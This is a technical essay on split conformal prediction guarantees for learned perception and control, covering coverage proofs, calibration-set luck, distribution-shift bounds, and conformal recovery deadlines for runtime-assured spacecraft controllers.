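# Split-conformal guarantees for learned perception and control, and how they hold up under distribution shift

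## How split conformal prediction turns past errors into a guarantee

Split conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding the error of a trained model. It uses the model's errors on data held out of training to compute a threshold that the next error will stay under with a chosen probability, such as 90 or 95 percent. The model can be anything from a fitted line to a large neural network, and the data can follow any distribution. Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues added the split version in 2002, according to the historical notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). Engineers have since applied the method to robots and vehicles. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys that work.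 One reason it gives for using the method is that the alternative, proving by analysis that a neural network meets its requirements, is NP-hard and scales badly with the size of the network.

A warehouse robot might use a camera and a neural network to estimate its distance from the shelves beside it, with a controller that steers by that estimate. The controller must keep the robot at least 30 centimetres from the shelves. If the estimate is never off by more than 12 centimetres, it can do so by keeping the estimated distance at or above 42 centimetres. But the network does not come with a bound on its error. Its average test error is not enough, because a robot with a small average error can still hit a shelf on the one run where the error is large.

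### The procedure

Split conformal prediction supplies the missing figure in four steps.

1. Train the network on one set of runs, then freeze it.
2. Collect n further runs that had no part in the training. They make up the *calibration set*.
3. Give each calibration run a *nonconformity score*, a number that is larger when the network did worse. For the warehouse robot this can be the largest error of the distance estimate during the run, measured against a laser survey or some other source of ground truth.
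4. Choose a permitted failure rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the half-brackets mean rounding up. This score is the *conformal threshold*.

The controller then treats the threshold as the largest error it must allow for. *Coverage* is the probability that a new run's score falls at or below the threshold, and the aim is a coverage of at least 1−α.

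The calibration runs must be kept out of training because a network fits its own training runs too well, so its errors there are smaller than on new runs. A subtler mistake, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, is to keep whichever of two trained networks has the lower error on the calibration set and then calibrate it on that same set. This breaks the guarantee because the calibration errors have already been used to choose the network, so model selection needs separate data.

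The quality of the network affects only the size of the threshold. A poor network gets a large threshold, and the guarantee still holds but may be useless. For example, an error bound of 80 centimetres is little help in an aisle one metre wide.

### Why the next error stays under the threshold

The calibration scores are S₁, …, Sₙ, and the score of the next run is Sₙ₊₁. The proof assumes only that these n+1 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent draws, such as marbles drawn from an urn without replacement.

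Suppose that no two scores tie, and line up all n+1 of them by size. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to stand in any of the n+1 places, so the chance that it stands in one of the lowest k places is exactly k/(n+1). Standing in one of those places is the same event as lying below the threshold. If the new score is among the lowest k, then at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, and the k-th smallest calibration score must lie above it. If it stands any higher, at least k calibration scores lie below it, and the threshold is one of them. Hence

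P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ threshold) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so the coverage also stays below 1−α+1/(n+1). The threshold is therefore hardly ever larger than it needs to be, given the network's actual errors. Ties can push the coverage past this upper limit, but they don't weaken the lower bound, because a new score equal to the threshold counts as covered. The argument uses only the ranks of the scores, so it doesn't depend on the network or the shape of the distribution.

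With n = 100 and α = 0.1, (n+1)(1−α) is 90.9, which rounds up to k = 91. The threshold is the 91st smallest score, with nine calibration runs above it, and the coverage is 91/101, or 0.901. Using the 90th score would give 90/101, or 0.891, slightly short of the target, even though 90 of the 100 calibration runs stayed at or under it. The formula uses n+1 because the new run is ranked along with the 100 calibration runs.

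The formula also sets a minimum on the amount of data. The k-th smallest of n scores exists only if k ≤ n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. For a 5 percent failure rate, the minimum is 19 runs, and the threshold is then the largest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, there is no finite threshold. Guaranteeing a 0.1 percent failure rate without assumptions about the distribution takes at least 999 runs.

### An unlucky calibration set

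The probability in the proof is *marginal coverage*, an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new run. It describes the coverage an engineer would get over many deployments by collecting 100 fresh calibration runs before each one. In practice, engineers calibrate once and then use the threshold for months. They get *calibration-conditional coverage*, which is the coverage given their one calibration set and depends on which runs happened to be in it. If those 100 runs were unusually easy, the threshold will be too low for as long as they use it.

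When the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the calibration-conditional coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution exactly. For each score, consider the fraction of all possible runs that would score lower. These fractions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the threshold's fraction is its coverage. Because the threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, its coverage is distributed like the k-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, which has this Beta distribution.

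In the example, coverage follows a Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03, so a coverage of 87 percent would be ordinary. Coverage is below 90 percent with probability 0.45, which is the chance that at most nine of the 100 calibration runs come from the worst tenth of all runs. It is below 85 percent for about one calibration set in eighteen. With 1,000 calibration runs, the standard deviation drops to about 0.01, but about 48 percent of calibration sets still give coverage below 90 percent, typically by a smaller margin.

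Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) found this spread when they compared conformal prediction with their own method in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*. In their toy problem, a system's true state is the sum of an observation and a hidden disturbance, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the system fails when the sum reaches a cutoff. The failure predictor uses only the observation. Different training datasets gave different calibrated predictors, all with a permitted error rate of 0.05. The average error rate across predictors met this target, as the theorem requires, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

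From this they argued that a designer with a single dataset has no assurance about the one predictor it yields. They preferred PAC-Bayes bounds, a learning-theory technique that lets the designer directly set the tolerated chance of a bad predictor. They wrote that reducing the fraction of bad predictors is "non-trivial" in conformal prediction.

The complaint about the marginal guarantee is fair, and the Beta law quantifies it. The remark about the remedy is too pessimistic, at least for split conformal prediction on independent data. Ten years earlier, Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, had shown that calibrating at a stricter level works. The threshold becomes the smallest score whose Beta law puts at most δ of its probability below 1−α, where δ is the small chance one will tolerate of an unlucky calibration set. With n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05,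 this is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. With probability at least 0.95 over the draw of the calibration set, the coverage is then at least 90 percent for as long as the threshold stays in use.

Vovk also gave a cruder shortcut that needs no Beta tables. It lowers α by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) and then runs the ordinary procedure. At n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the correction is 0.12, which is larger than α, so the procedure gives no threshold. The corrected α becomes positive only at about 150 runs, while the exact version can work with as few as 29.

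The stricter level, which guards against an unlucky calibration set, adds a correction that shrinks like 1/√n. Farid and colleagues noted that the slack in conformal prediction shrinks like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for PAC-Bayes bounds, but the faster rate applies only to the marginal guarantee. When both methods give the same kind of guarantee, conformal prediction loses its advantage in rate.

The recipe requires independent calibration runs, because the Beta law fails for data that are only exchangeable. It also requires the split procedure. Full conformal prediction, the older form, refits the model for every candidate answer, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some score functions its coverage is zero for about a fraction α of training sets.

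### Why there is no guarantee for each input

Even with a lucky calibration set, coverage is an average over deployment conditions. Suppose one run in nine takes place at night. A threshold that covers 95 percent of day runs and 50 percent of night runs then has an overall coverage of exactly 90 percent.

It would be better to have coverage of at least 1−α for every individual input. Without assumptions, only a method that gives useless answers can guarantee this. Vovk proved a version of this result, building on a lemma by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. Suppose a method guarantees such coverage for all distributions, and let x be one input, such as an exact camera image. Images vary continuously, so the calibration set will almost surely not contain x. Now suppose the world is slightly different: with a tiny probability ε, the robot meets exactly the image x, and the true distance is then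 some absurd value y. If ε is small enough, n calibration runs will almost never include this case, so the method receives the same data as before and gives the same answers. But in the altered world the true distance at x is always y, so the method must include y among the possible distances at x with probability at least 1−α. Since its answers are the same in both worlds, this must also hold in the original one. The same argument works for any y, however large, so the error bound at x must be infinite with probability at least 1−α.

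The theorem's limit depends on requiring the method to work in all cases, even for an image whose true distance is unrelated to that of similar images. Physical sensors rarely behave that way, so an engineer who assumes some smoothness can do better than the theorem allows. An engineer can also do better by settling for guarantees over a few groups, such as day and night. If each group has its own calibration set and threshold, each gets its own guarantee, but each also needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs.

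A less demanding approach is to divide each error by its predicted size. Lindemann and colleagues describe a version that uses a second neural network to predict the size. The bound is then wider at night and tighter by day, which may make coverage much more even, though the theorem still guarantees only average coverage.

### The run as the unit of calibration

The warehouse robot makes perhaps 100 distance estimates in a run, so 100 calibration runs contain 10,000 estimates. Errors within a run are related, so these estimates can't be treated as 10,000 separate calibration cases. If glare from a window throws off the estimate at one step, it will throw off the next few as well, and the 100 errors from a single run may carry little more information than one error would.

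A guarantee for a single step is also too weak for the controller, which needs all 100 estimates to stay under their bounds. If each estimate did so with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all 100 would do so with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, which is less than 3 in 100,000.

Treating each run as a single data point solves both problems. Each run's score is its maximum error over all steps, so the threshold bounds every error in a new run simultaneously with probability 1−α. Dependence between steps does not matter because the proof compares only whole runs. Farid and colleagues make the same point about their own bounds, where the states along a trajectory are dependent but the trajectories, each counted as one data point, are independent.

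The alternative is a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. To keep the failure rate of a 100-step run under 10 percent, one calibrates each step separately at 0.1 percent. This is valid however the errors at different steps depend on one another, but it needs at least 999 calibration runs, whereas calibrating on each run's maximum score needs only nine. The union bound also overstates the failure rate when errors occur together. A burst of glare can produce a dozen large errors in a run that fails only once, but the bound counts each error separately.

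| Permitted failure rate α per run | Fewest runs, maximum score | Fewest runs, maximum score, with 95% confidence in the one calibration set | Fewest runs, union bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 999 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 1,999 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 9,999 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 99,999 |

The union bound has the advantage of giving each step its own threshold. Errors often grow over a run, and a single threshold based on the maximum error then reflects the late steps and is far too loose for the early ones. The usual fix is to divide the error at each step by the typical error for that step before taking the maximum. Those typical errors must come from data outside the calibration set.

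Lindemann and colleagues give a small example of a controller that uses a threshold computed from maximum errors. A simulated robot has to be within 0.6 units of one location at time 5 and of another at time 15, with probability 0.95, but the two locations are measured only by noisy sensors. The score of each calibration run is the larger of the two sensor errors, and these scores give a threshold C. The planner then plans a path that passes within 0.6 − C of each *measured* location at the required time. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each true location is at most the distance to the measured one plus the sensor error, so the robot is within 0.6 of both true locations whenever both errors are below C.

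They repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three calibration set sizes and counted how often a new pair of sensor errors stayed under the threshold. The fractions were 0.963 with 100 calibration runs, 0.947 with 500 and 0.957 with 1,000. The 0.947 is below the target of 0.95, but the gap is smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.01 for 500 repetitions. The calibration and test data came from the same simulator, which made the check easier to pass.

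### When deployment differs from calibration

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution that produced the calibration data and the one encountered in deployment. It breaks exchangeability because the new run's error is no longer equally likely to take any rank when sorted with the calibration errors.

Statisticians single out two kinds of distribution shift because they are comparatively easy to repair. In covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same, as when the warehouse robot works more nights than it did during calibration. In label shift, the correct answers change in frequency but the inputs for each answer look the same as before, as when the shelves are moved closer together and short distances come up more often. If an engineer can estimate how much the frequencies have changed, weighting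 the calibration scores accordingly restores the guarantee. A scratched lens is a harder case because it changes what a given distance looks like.

Robots also face other kinds of distribution shift. Lindemann and colleagues point to calibration in simulators, which never match reality however photorealistic they are, and to traffic and weather that the calibration runs did not include. A distribution can also drift over time. When Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) applied ordinary conformal prediction to Australian electricity usage records in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, coverage fell far below the 90 percent target for a substantial stretch of time. Systems that can measure their true errors during operation can at least adjust the threshold in response.

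*Closed-loop shift* arises because the controller's own actions change which states and observations occur. Unlike the weather, the robot reacts to its error bound. With a threshold of 12 centimetres, the warehouse controller will steer further from the near shelf than it did in the calibration runs, so its camera will see the aisle from positions that those runs seldom visited.

How much coverage can a shift destroy? A short argument gives a limit. Let P be the distribution of scores in calibration, Q their distribution in deployment, and q a fixed threshold. The *total variation distance* d between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. "The score is at most q" is an event. The two distributions can therefore disagree about it by at most d, and

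Q(score ≤ q) ≥ P(score ≤ q) − d.

This holds for every value of q, so it also holds on average over calibration sets, and the marginal coverage in deployment is at least 1−α−d. With the stricter level, the coverage in deployment is at least 1−α−d with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set.

Suppose the share of night runs rises from one in nine to one in two, while coverage stays at 95 percent by day and 50 percent at night. Overall coverage then drops from 90 percent to 72.5 percent, a loss of 17.5 points. The share of night runs has risen by 39 points, so the total variation distance between the old and new score distributions is between 17.5 and 39 points, depending on how much night errors overlap with day errors. The loss is within the formula's bound, possibly by a wide margin.

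The loss adds to the permitted failure rate, so it matters proportionally more when that rate is low. A distance of 0.01 raises a permitted rate of 10 percent to at most 11 percent. But it can raise a rate of 0.1 percent, which took 999 runs to reach, to as much as 1.1 percent, eleven times the intended rate.

The distance in the formula is between scores, and Barber and colleagues stress that it can be much smaller than the distance between the raw data. Two sets of camera images may differ in thousands of ways, most of which don't affect the network's error. For example, if posters don't affect the network's output, putting up new ones on the warehouse walls shifts the images without shifting the scores.

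They also prove a bound without assuming anything about how the data points depend on one another, so it covers drift within the calibration set too. For independent but shifted data, restating their bound in terms of the distance between individual data points can introduce a factor of up to two. The simple argument avoids that factor because the threshold is fixed before the new run is drawn.

The distance d is rarely known. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, derive the same total variation bound and call the distance impractical to estimate from samples without a formula for the densities. They replace it with a family of distances that can be estimated from samples, some of them without knowing the correct answers in deployment. However, their main bounds limit the loss of coverage averaged over all values of α between 0 and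 1, so the loss at the α an engineer has chosen can still be large.

Another option is to replace d, the total variation distance, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. This works because the argument only involves events of the form "the score is at most q". The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is never larger than the total variation distance and is often far smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) derives coverage bounds of this type and gives an example where the total variation bound is too loose to certify anything, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version still yields an interval with 90 percent coverage in the limit of large samples.

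An engineer can also estimate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from samples. By a standard inequality, 100 deployment runs with known true errors bound the deployment curve from one side to within about 12 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. That is too coarse to preserve a 90 percent guarantee. An engineer who had 100 such runs could instead drop the old calibration set and calibrate on those runs.

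In a closed loop, d is even harder to determine, because Q depends on the controller and the controller depends on the threshold. Small changes also add up over a run. If the new controller changes the distribution of each observation, given everything before it, by at most 0.001 in total variation, the distribution of whole runs can change by as much as 0.1 over 100 steps. The warehouse robot's failure rate could then rise from 10 percent to 20 percent.

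## Recovery deadlines for controllers that adapt after a fault

Split conformal prediction can bound a length of time as well as an error. Engineers can use it to decide how long a controller may try to recover from a fault before a simpler one takes over. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) does this for a simulated spacecraft whose learned controller must identify what has failed while still steering.

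*Runtime assurance* is a design in which a monitor hands control from an unverified controller to a verified one when some condition is violated. The verified controller, or the safe manoeuvre it carries out, is the *fallback*. The design is attractive for learned control because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, not the neural network. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, describe the Simplex architecture as one instance, in which a trusted controller takes over the whole system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a similar system in an F-16 fighter. A student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system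 automatically pulled it out of the dive.

Designers often make the monitor latch, so that the fallback keeps control permanently after the first violation. This prevents rapid switching and removes the need to prove when it is safe to return control. Latching sacrifices little when the controller is merely unreliable, but it can remove nearly all the benefit of a controller that learns about a fault by acting, because that controller can no longer act once the fallback takes over.

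Suppose a spacecraft actuator starts to push opposite to its commands. At zero commanded torque, a reversed actuator behaves like a healthy one, so the controller can detect the reversal only by issuing a command and measuring the result. Its first correction increases the pointing error. The controller uses that increase to determine that it should reverse its later commands, but the same increase can trip a monitor. A latching monitor with a tight limit will therefore shut the controller off just as the controller begins to identify the fault.

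Shojaei's controller uses Rapid Motor Adaptation, a technique from legged robotics in which a network estimates hidden properties of the machine from its recent commands and motions. The controller trains on simulated faults drawn at random from a chosen range. Within that range, it recovered from 97.8 percent of reversed-actuator faults ("sign faults") and 94.4 percent of faults that scale an actuator's strength up or down ("gain faults"). Neither a conventional controller with no knowledge of the fault nor a controller trained from scratch by reinforcement learning recovered from any of these faults. The best classical adaptive controller recovered from 55 percent of the gain faults. Shojaei found that a latching shield could suppress the adaptive controller's ability to recover. Adding a split-conformal recovery deadline kept the controller 94.5 percent autonomous, while the shield still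 caught runs that failed to recover.

### The score and the decision rule

The nonconformity score is the *recovery time*, which is how long the controller takes to return to its safe set after an injected fault, for instance to within two degrees of the intended direction. An engineer measures it by injecting faults into simulated or real runs. The conformal threshold of the measured times is the *recovery deadline*.

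The definition of "return" needs to exclude brief entries into the safe set. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) reports a simulation in which a controller with no safety margin started outside the safe set and entered it after 0.707 seconds, then left again and ended the run much further outside than it had started. Stopping the clock at the first crossing would have counted this as a quick recovery. One option is to require the state to stay in the safe set for a fixed period, such as ten seconds, and to include that period in the recovery time. The monitor can then determine at the deadline whether the controller has recovered, without predicting its later behavior.

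In operation the rule works as follows.

1. When the fault detector raises an alarm, the clock starts. The adaptive controller keeps control, even outside its safe set.
2. If it recovers before the deadline, the clock stops and it carries on.
3. If it has not recovered by the deadline, the fallback takes over.
4. Throughout, a verified monitor watches a hard limit further out. If the state is about to cross that limit, the fallback takes over at once, however much time is left.

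The hard limit might be a pointing error of 30 degrees, beyond which a camera would face the Sun. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) built a filter for a related limit, a line-of-sight constraint that a spacecraft must meet despite disturbance torques. Shojaei's shield enforces nine rules written in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "this must always hold". The model checker Kind 2 verified that the shield's predictor is sound.

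Safety in this design comes from the fourth step. If the conformal deadline is too short, the fallback replaces a controller that would have recovered, and the mission loses some autonomy. If the deadline is too long, the spacecraft spends more time pointing the wrong way, but the monitor still stops it at the hard limit. Even if the statistical guarantee fails, the spacecraft breaches that limit only if the monitor or the fallback also fails.

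That division holds only if the fallback works on the damaged machine. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, who proposed a fault-tolerant version of Simplex, point out that physical failures change a system's dynamics, so a Simplex design made for the healthy system may not work on the faulty one. Shojaei's conventional controller, which had a zero percent recovery rate, illustrates the danger. Even a simple, well-understood controller that pushes against the error will push the wrong way through a reversed actuator. The fallback must therefore tolerate the same faults or use actuators they don't affect, and the proof of the hard limit must cover those faults.

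The monitor must also check often enough, since the state keeps moving between checks. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, Nigam and Talcott (2023) treat this requirement as a separate verification problem from proving that a system returns to a low-risk state within a bounded time.

For the statistics to be valid, the calibration runs must match this rule. They must start the clock at the same event, because measuring recovery time from the fault rather than the alarm adds the detection delay. They must also have the hard-limit monitor on, because some simulated runs will recover only after passing through states that the monitor would never allow in flight, and these count as failures.

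Unlike the warehouse robot's error bound, a recovery deadline doesn't affect a run until it expires, and by then the controller has either recovered in time or failed to. Changing the deadline therefore causes no closed-loop shift in the recovery time it is meant to bound. Retraining the controller or moving the hard limit does change the recovery times, so either one requires new calibration runs.

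### Ninety-nine faults, some without recovery

Suppose an engineer records recovery times for 99 faults and permits a failure rate of α = 0.05. Then k = ⌈100 × 0.95⌉ = 95, and the deadline is the 95th smallest recovery time. By the rank argument, the controller will recover from a new fault from the same distribution by this deadline with probability at least 95 percent, on average over calibration sets.

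Runs that never recover stay in the list with an infinite recovery time. Exact values above the threshold don't matter, so the engineer can stop each simulation after ten minutes and record an infinite time for any run that hasn't recovered, even if the controller might have succeeded in the eleventh minute. If four of the 99 runs never recover, the deadline is the 95th smallest time, which is that of the slowest run that did recover. If five never recover, only 94 finite times remain and the deadline is infinite.

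An infinite deadline is the correct answer to the engineer's question. If more than 5 percent of faults are unrecoverable, no finite deadline is long enough for the controller to recover from 95 percent of faults. But an infinite deadline is useless in a decision rule, because the third step would never be used and the hard-limit monitor would have to catch every failure alone.

Guarding against an unlucky calibration set makes the requirement much stricter. For 95 percent confidence that the deadline from a particular set of 99 runs reaches its target coverage, the deadline must be the 98th smallest recovery time instead of the 95th, and it becomes infinite if two or more runs never recover.

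The alternative is to discard the runs that did not recover and calibrate on the rest. With five failures, 94 runs remain, k is ⌈95 × 0.95⌉ = 91, and the deadline is the 91st smallest recovery time. This deadline is finite, but its guarantee covers only faults from which the controller would eventually recover. At least 95 percent of those recoveries will finish by the deadline. This limits how often the fallback interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded, but not how often the fallback takes over, because the guarantee excludes faults from which the controller would never recover. If a fraction p of faults is recoverable, the guaranteed share of all faults recovered on time is only p × 0.95. At Shojaei's rates, this is 92.9 percent for sign faults and 89.7 percent for gain faults.

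Those recovery rates also limit which deadlines are possible. Only 94.4 percent of the gain faults ended in recovery, slightly less than the 95 percent that α = 0.05 requires. With 99 gain faults, about two calibration sets in three would contain five or more failures and give an infinite deadline, and with more data this becomes nearly certain. For sign faults, which had a 97.8 percent recovery rate, about 7 percent of calibration sets of that size would give an infinite deadline. To get a finite deadline reliably, the engineer has to calibrate only on recovered runs, include enough sign faults to lift the overall recovery rate above 95 percent, or accept a larger α. Shojaei's claim that the shield still catches non-recovery is consistent with calibration on all faults or only on recovered ones, since any finite deadline eventually ends a failed attempt. The 94.5 percent autonomy figure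 doesn't show which was used either.

The all-faults version is more informative for a mission planner because it predicts how often the fallback will be needed. The recovered-only version is better for setting the deadline when the controller's success rate is low, but an engineer who uses it should state the recovery rate next to the deadline.

Either certificate applies to one fault at a time. A spacecraft that has ten independent faults, each with a 5 percent chance of missing the recovery deadline, has about a 40 percent chance of missing at least one deadline. If the fallback latches, the learned controller stays off for the rest of the mission after the first miss.

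### A change in the mix of faults

Calibration faults come from a programmed generator, which may not produce fault types in the proportions that occur in flight. Suppose 80 percent of the calibration faults are sign faults and 20 percent are gain faults, while in flight the two are equally common. If the controller recovers by the deadline from 97 percent of sign faults and 87 percent of gain faults, the deadline has 95 percent coverage in calibration but only 92 percent in flight.

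If the new proportions are known, weighting the calibration runs repairs this. Each run's weight is the frequency of its fault type in deployment divided by its frequency in calibration:

sign faults: 0.5/0.8 = 0.625; gain faults: 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

The repair assumes that the recovery times *within* each type have not changed.

The derivation adapts the rank argument. Shuffle the n calibration runs together with the new one, and ask which of the n+1 is the new run. Without a shift, each is equally likely. With a shift, supposing that run i is the new one means that it came from the deployment distribution instead of the calibration distribution, which multiplies the probability of the data by its weight wᵢ. The chance that run i is the new one is therefore wᵢ divided by the sum of all n+1 weights. The probability that the new run is among the fastest recoveries is then the share of the total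 weight that those recoveries hold. The deadline becomes the smallest time t for which

Σ wᵢ (over calibration runs with Tᵢ ≤ t) ≥ (1−α) × (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new),

where Tᵢ is the recovery time of run i. The new run's weight appears on the right but not on the left, because its recovery time is unknown and the formula treats it as infinite. If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule.

With 79 sign faults and 20 gain faults, the weights add up to 49.375 + 50 = 99.375. The fault type is still unknown when the alarm goes off, so the spacecraft should use the larger weight for w_new, which gives the longer deadline. The right-hand side is then 0.95 × 101.875, or 96.78. At most 2.59 units of weight may therefore lie beyond the deadline, which allows for one gain fault or four sign faults. If the controller does not recover from two of the gain faults, the deadline is infinite.

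At Shojaei's recovery rates, about one in six calibration sets of this composition would give an infinite deadline without weights, and more than six in ten would with weights. The increase is partly because the deployment mix is harder. Faults that defeat the controller make up 2.9 percent of the calibration mix and 3.9 percent of the deployment mix, so in deployment only 1.1 of the permitted 5 percentage points are left for slow recoveries. The rest of the increase comes from a smaller effective sample size. By a standard measure, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 99 weighted runs are equivalent to about 63 unweighted ones. Engineers who can choose which faults to inject do better to use the expected deployment proportions from the start. When those proportions are estimates, the weights also contain error, and the exact guarantee no longer holds.

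An engineer who doesn't know the deployment mix can use Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each fault type separately, as with the warehouse robot's day and night runs. For the 79 sign faults, k = ⌈80 × 0.95⌉ = 76, so the deadline stays finite even if three runs never recover. For the 20 gain faults, k = ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20, so the deadline is the longest recovery time, and a single failure makes it infinite. At a recovery rate of 94.4 percent, the chance that all 20 runs recover is only about 32 percent. More gain faults would not help at this α, since 5.6 percent of them never end in recovery and α allows only 5 percent.

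| Calibration method, α = 0.05 | Deadline | Non-recovering runs it can absorb | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 runs | 95th smallest time | 4 | Missed deadlines in the calibration mix |
| Recovered runs only (94 of 99) | 91st smallest time | Any number, if at least 19 runs recover | Recoveries that the fallback cuts short |
| All 99 runs, weighted to a 50/50 mix | First time with at most 2.59 units of weight beyond it | 1 gain fault or 4 sign faults | Missed deadlines in the 50/50 mix |
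| 79 sign faults alone | 76th smallest time | 3 | Missed deadlines among sign faults |
| 20 gain faults alone | 20th smallest time | 0 | Missed deadlines among gain faults |

Separate deadlines for the two fault types hold for any mix of them, but the monitor has to know which deadline to apply. The longer one is the safe choice. Alternatively, the controller's estimate of the fault type could set the deadline, with the calibration runs grouped by the same estimate. The guarantee then holds for each *estimated* type, but a change in the mix can break it. If gain faults become more common, a larger share of the faults that the controller labels as sign faults will be gain faults, and the recovery times in that group will change.

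### Faults outside the training range

The deadline is harder to meet when a fault is unlike any in the training simulations. When Shojaei tested a retrained controller on faults beyond the training range, it recovered from only 57 to 67 percent of them. Training on four times as much data from inside the range made the result worse, so Shojaei concluded that generalisation depends on the breadth of the simulated faults, not the amount of data.

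A deadline's coverage cannot exceed the recovery rate. If an engineer calibrates a deadline on faults inside the range and promises 95 percent coverage, at most 67 percent of faults outside the range will end in recovery on time, and possibly no more than 57 percent, which is at least 28 points below the promise. Calibrating on the out-of-range faults themselves would give an infinite deadline for any α much below 0.33 if the recovery rate is 67 percent, or much below 0.43 if it is 57 percent.

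Weighting cannot correct for a fault type that never occurs in calibration, because its calibration frequency is zero and its weight would be infinite. Extra calibration runs from inside the range make the deadline more precise for familiar faults but no more informative about others. Calibrating on recovered runs avoids the infinity, but that certificate also depends on recoveries being as fast as before, and a recovery rate of 57 to 67 percent gives no reason to expect that.

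Under the decision rule, at least a third of these faults would end with the fallback in control, many after the full wait for a recovery that would never happen. The spacecraft's safety would then depend much more on the fallback. If the fallback failed in one takeover in a hundred, the spacecraft would be lost in one fault out of 2,000 at a 5 percent takeover rate, and in one out of 250 at a 40 percent rate.

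John Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes the same boundary in certifying adaptive flight control for damaged aircraft. Rushby argues that any certificate rests on assumptions about the damage. If the damage fits those assumptions, certification is conceptually a standard problem, but if it doesn't, simulations provide only weak assurance. He says useful assumptions are almost impossible to state. When part of a flight surface breaks, for example, it matters whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. A conformal deadline also rests on such an assumption, the list of faults the engineer chose to inject, but that list is at least explicit and others can inspect it.

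### Time needed and time available

The recovery deadline estimates how much time the controller needs. How much time it has depends on where the system is and how fast it is moving. The F-16 was losing more than 900 feet a second and at that rate would have hit the ground in less than nine seconds, so a guarantee of recovery within twelve seconds would not have been enough.

Researchers who study sensor attacks, in which an intruder feeds false readings to a controller, use a model of the system to compute the time *available* for recovery. *Real-time Attack-recovery for Cyber-physical Systems Using Linear-quadratic Regulator* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the last trustworthy sensor readings to compute a set of states that must contain the true one. It then assumes the control input stays constant and uses a linear model with bounded disturbances to project this set forward one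 time step at a time. The deadline is the last step before the set touches an unsafe state. A separate optimiser looks for a sequence of commands that brings the system back to its target by then.

In their quadrotor simulation, which used steps of 0.02 seconds, the recovery deadline was 18 steps, or 0.36 seconds. Raising the bound on the disturbance eightfold shortened the deadline by only one step. But it cut the whole plan, which includes the time the quadrotor could be held at its target, from 209 steps to 16, fewer than the 17 allotted to recovery.

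Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can compute such a deadline in advance, because it depends on the system's state when the attack comes. A conformal recovery deadline is a single number, fixed before launch. The two fit together in a short inequality. If q is the conformal deadline, T the recovery time and A the time available after a given fault, then

P(T ≤ A) ≥ 1 − α − P(A < q).

The controller recovers before the danger point with probability 1−α minus the probability that the time available is shorter than the deadline. The subtracted probability may be negligible for a spacecraft drifting slowly far from any limit, but for a low-flying aircraft it may cancel most of the 1−α, and the hard-limit monitor will usually act first.

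The time available for recovery also affects how sensitive the fault alarm should be. *Recovery-Guaranteed Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xu, Chen and colleagues) sets the alarm threshold as high as possible while keeping the system recoverable for a chosen number of future steps. A more sensitive alarm leaves more time to recover but triggers needless recoveries, as does a shield that latches at the first breach.

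Some of this work can be done before deployment. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) uses a model offline to compute how long a safety certificate will stay valid, so the onboard scheduler needs only the result. The time available can also be estimated from data. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulate manoeuvres of aircraft with uncertain parameters and learn a calibrated estimate of short-term risk that a test pilot can use to decide when to abort.

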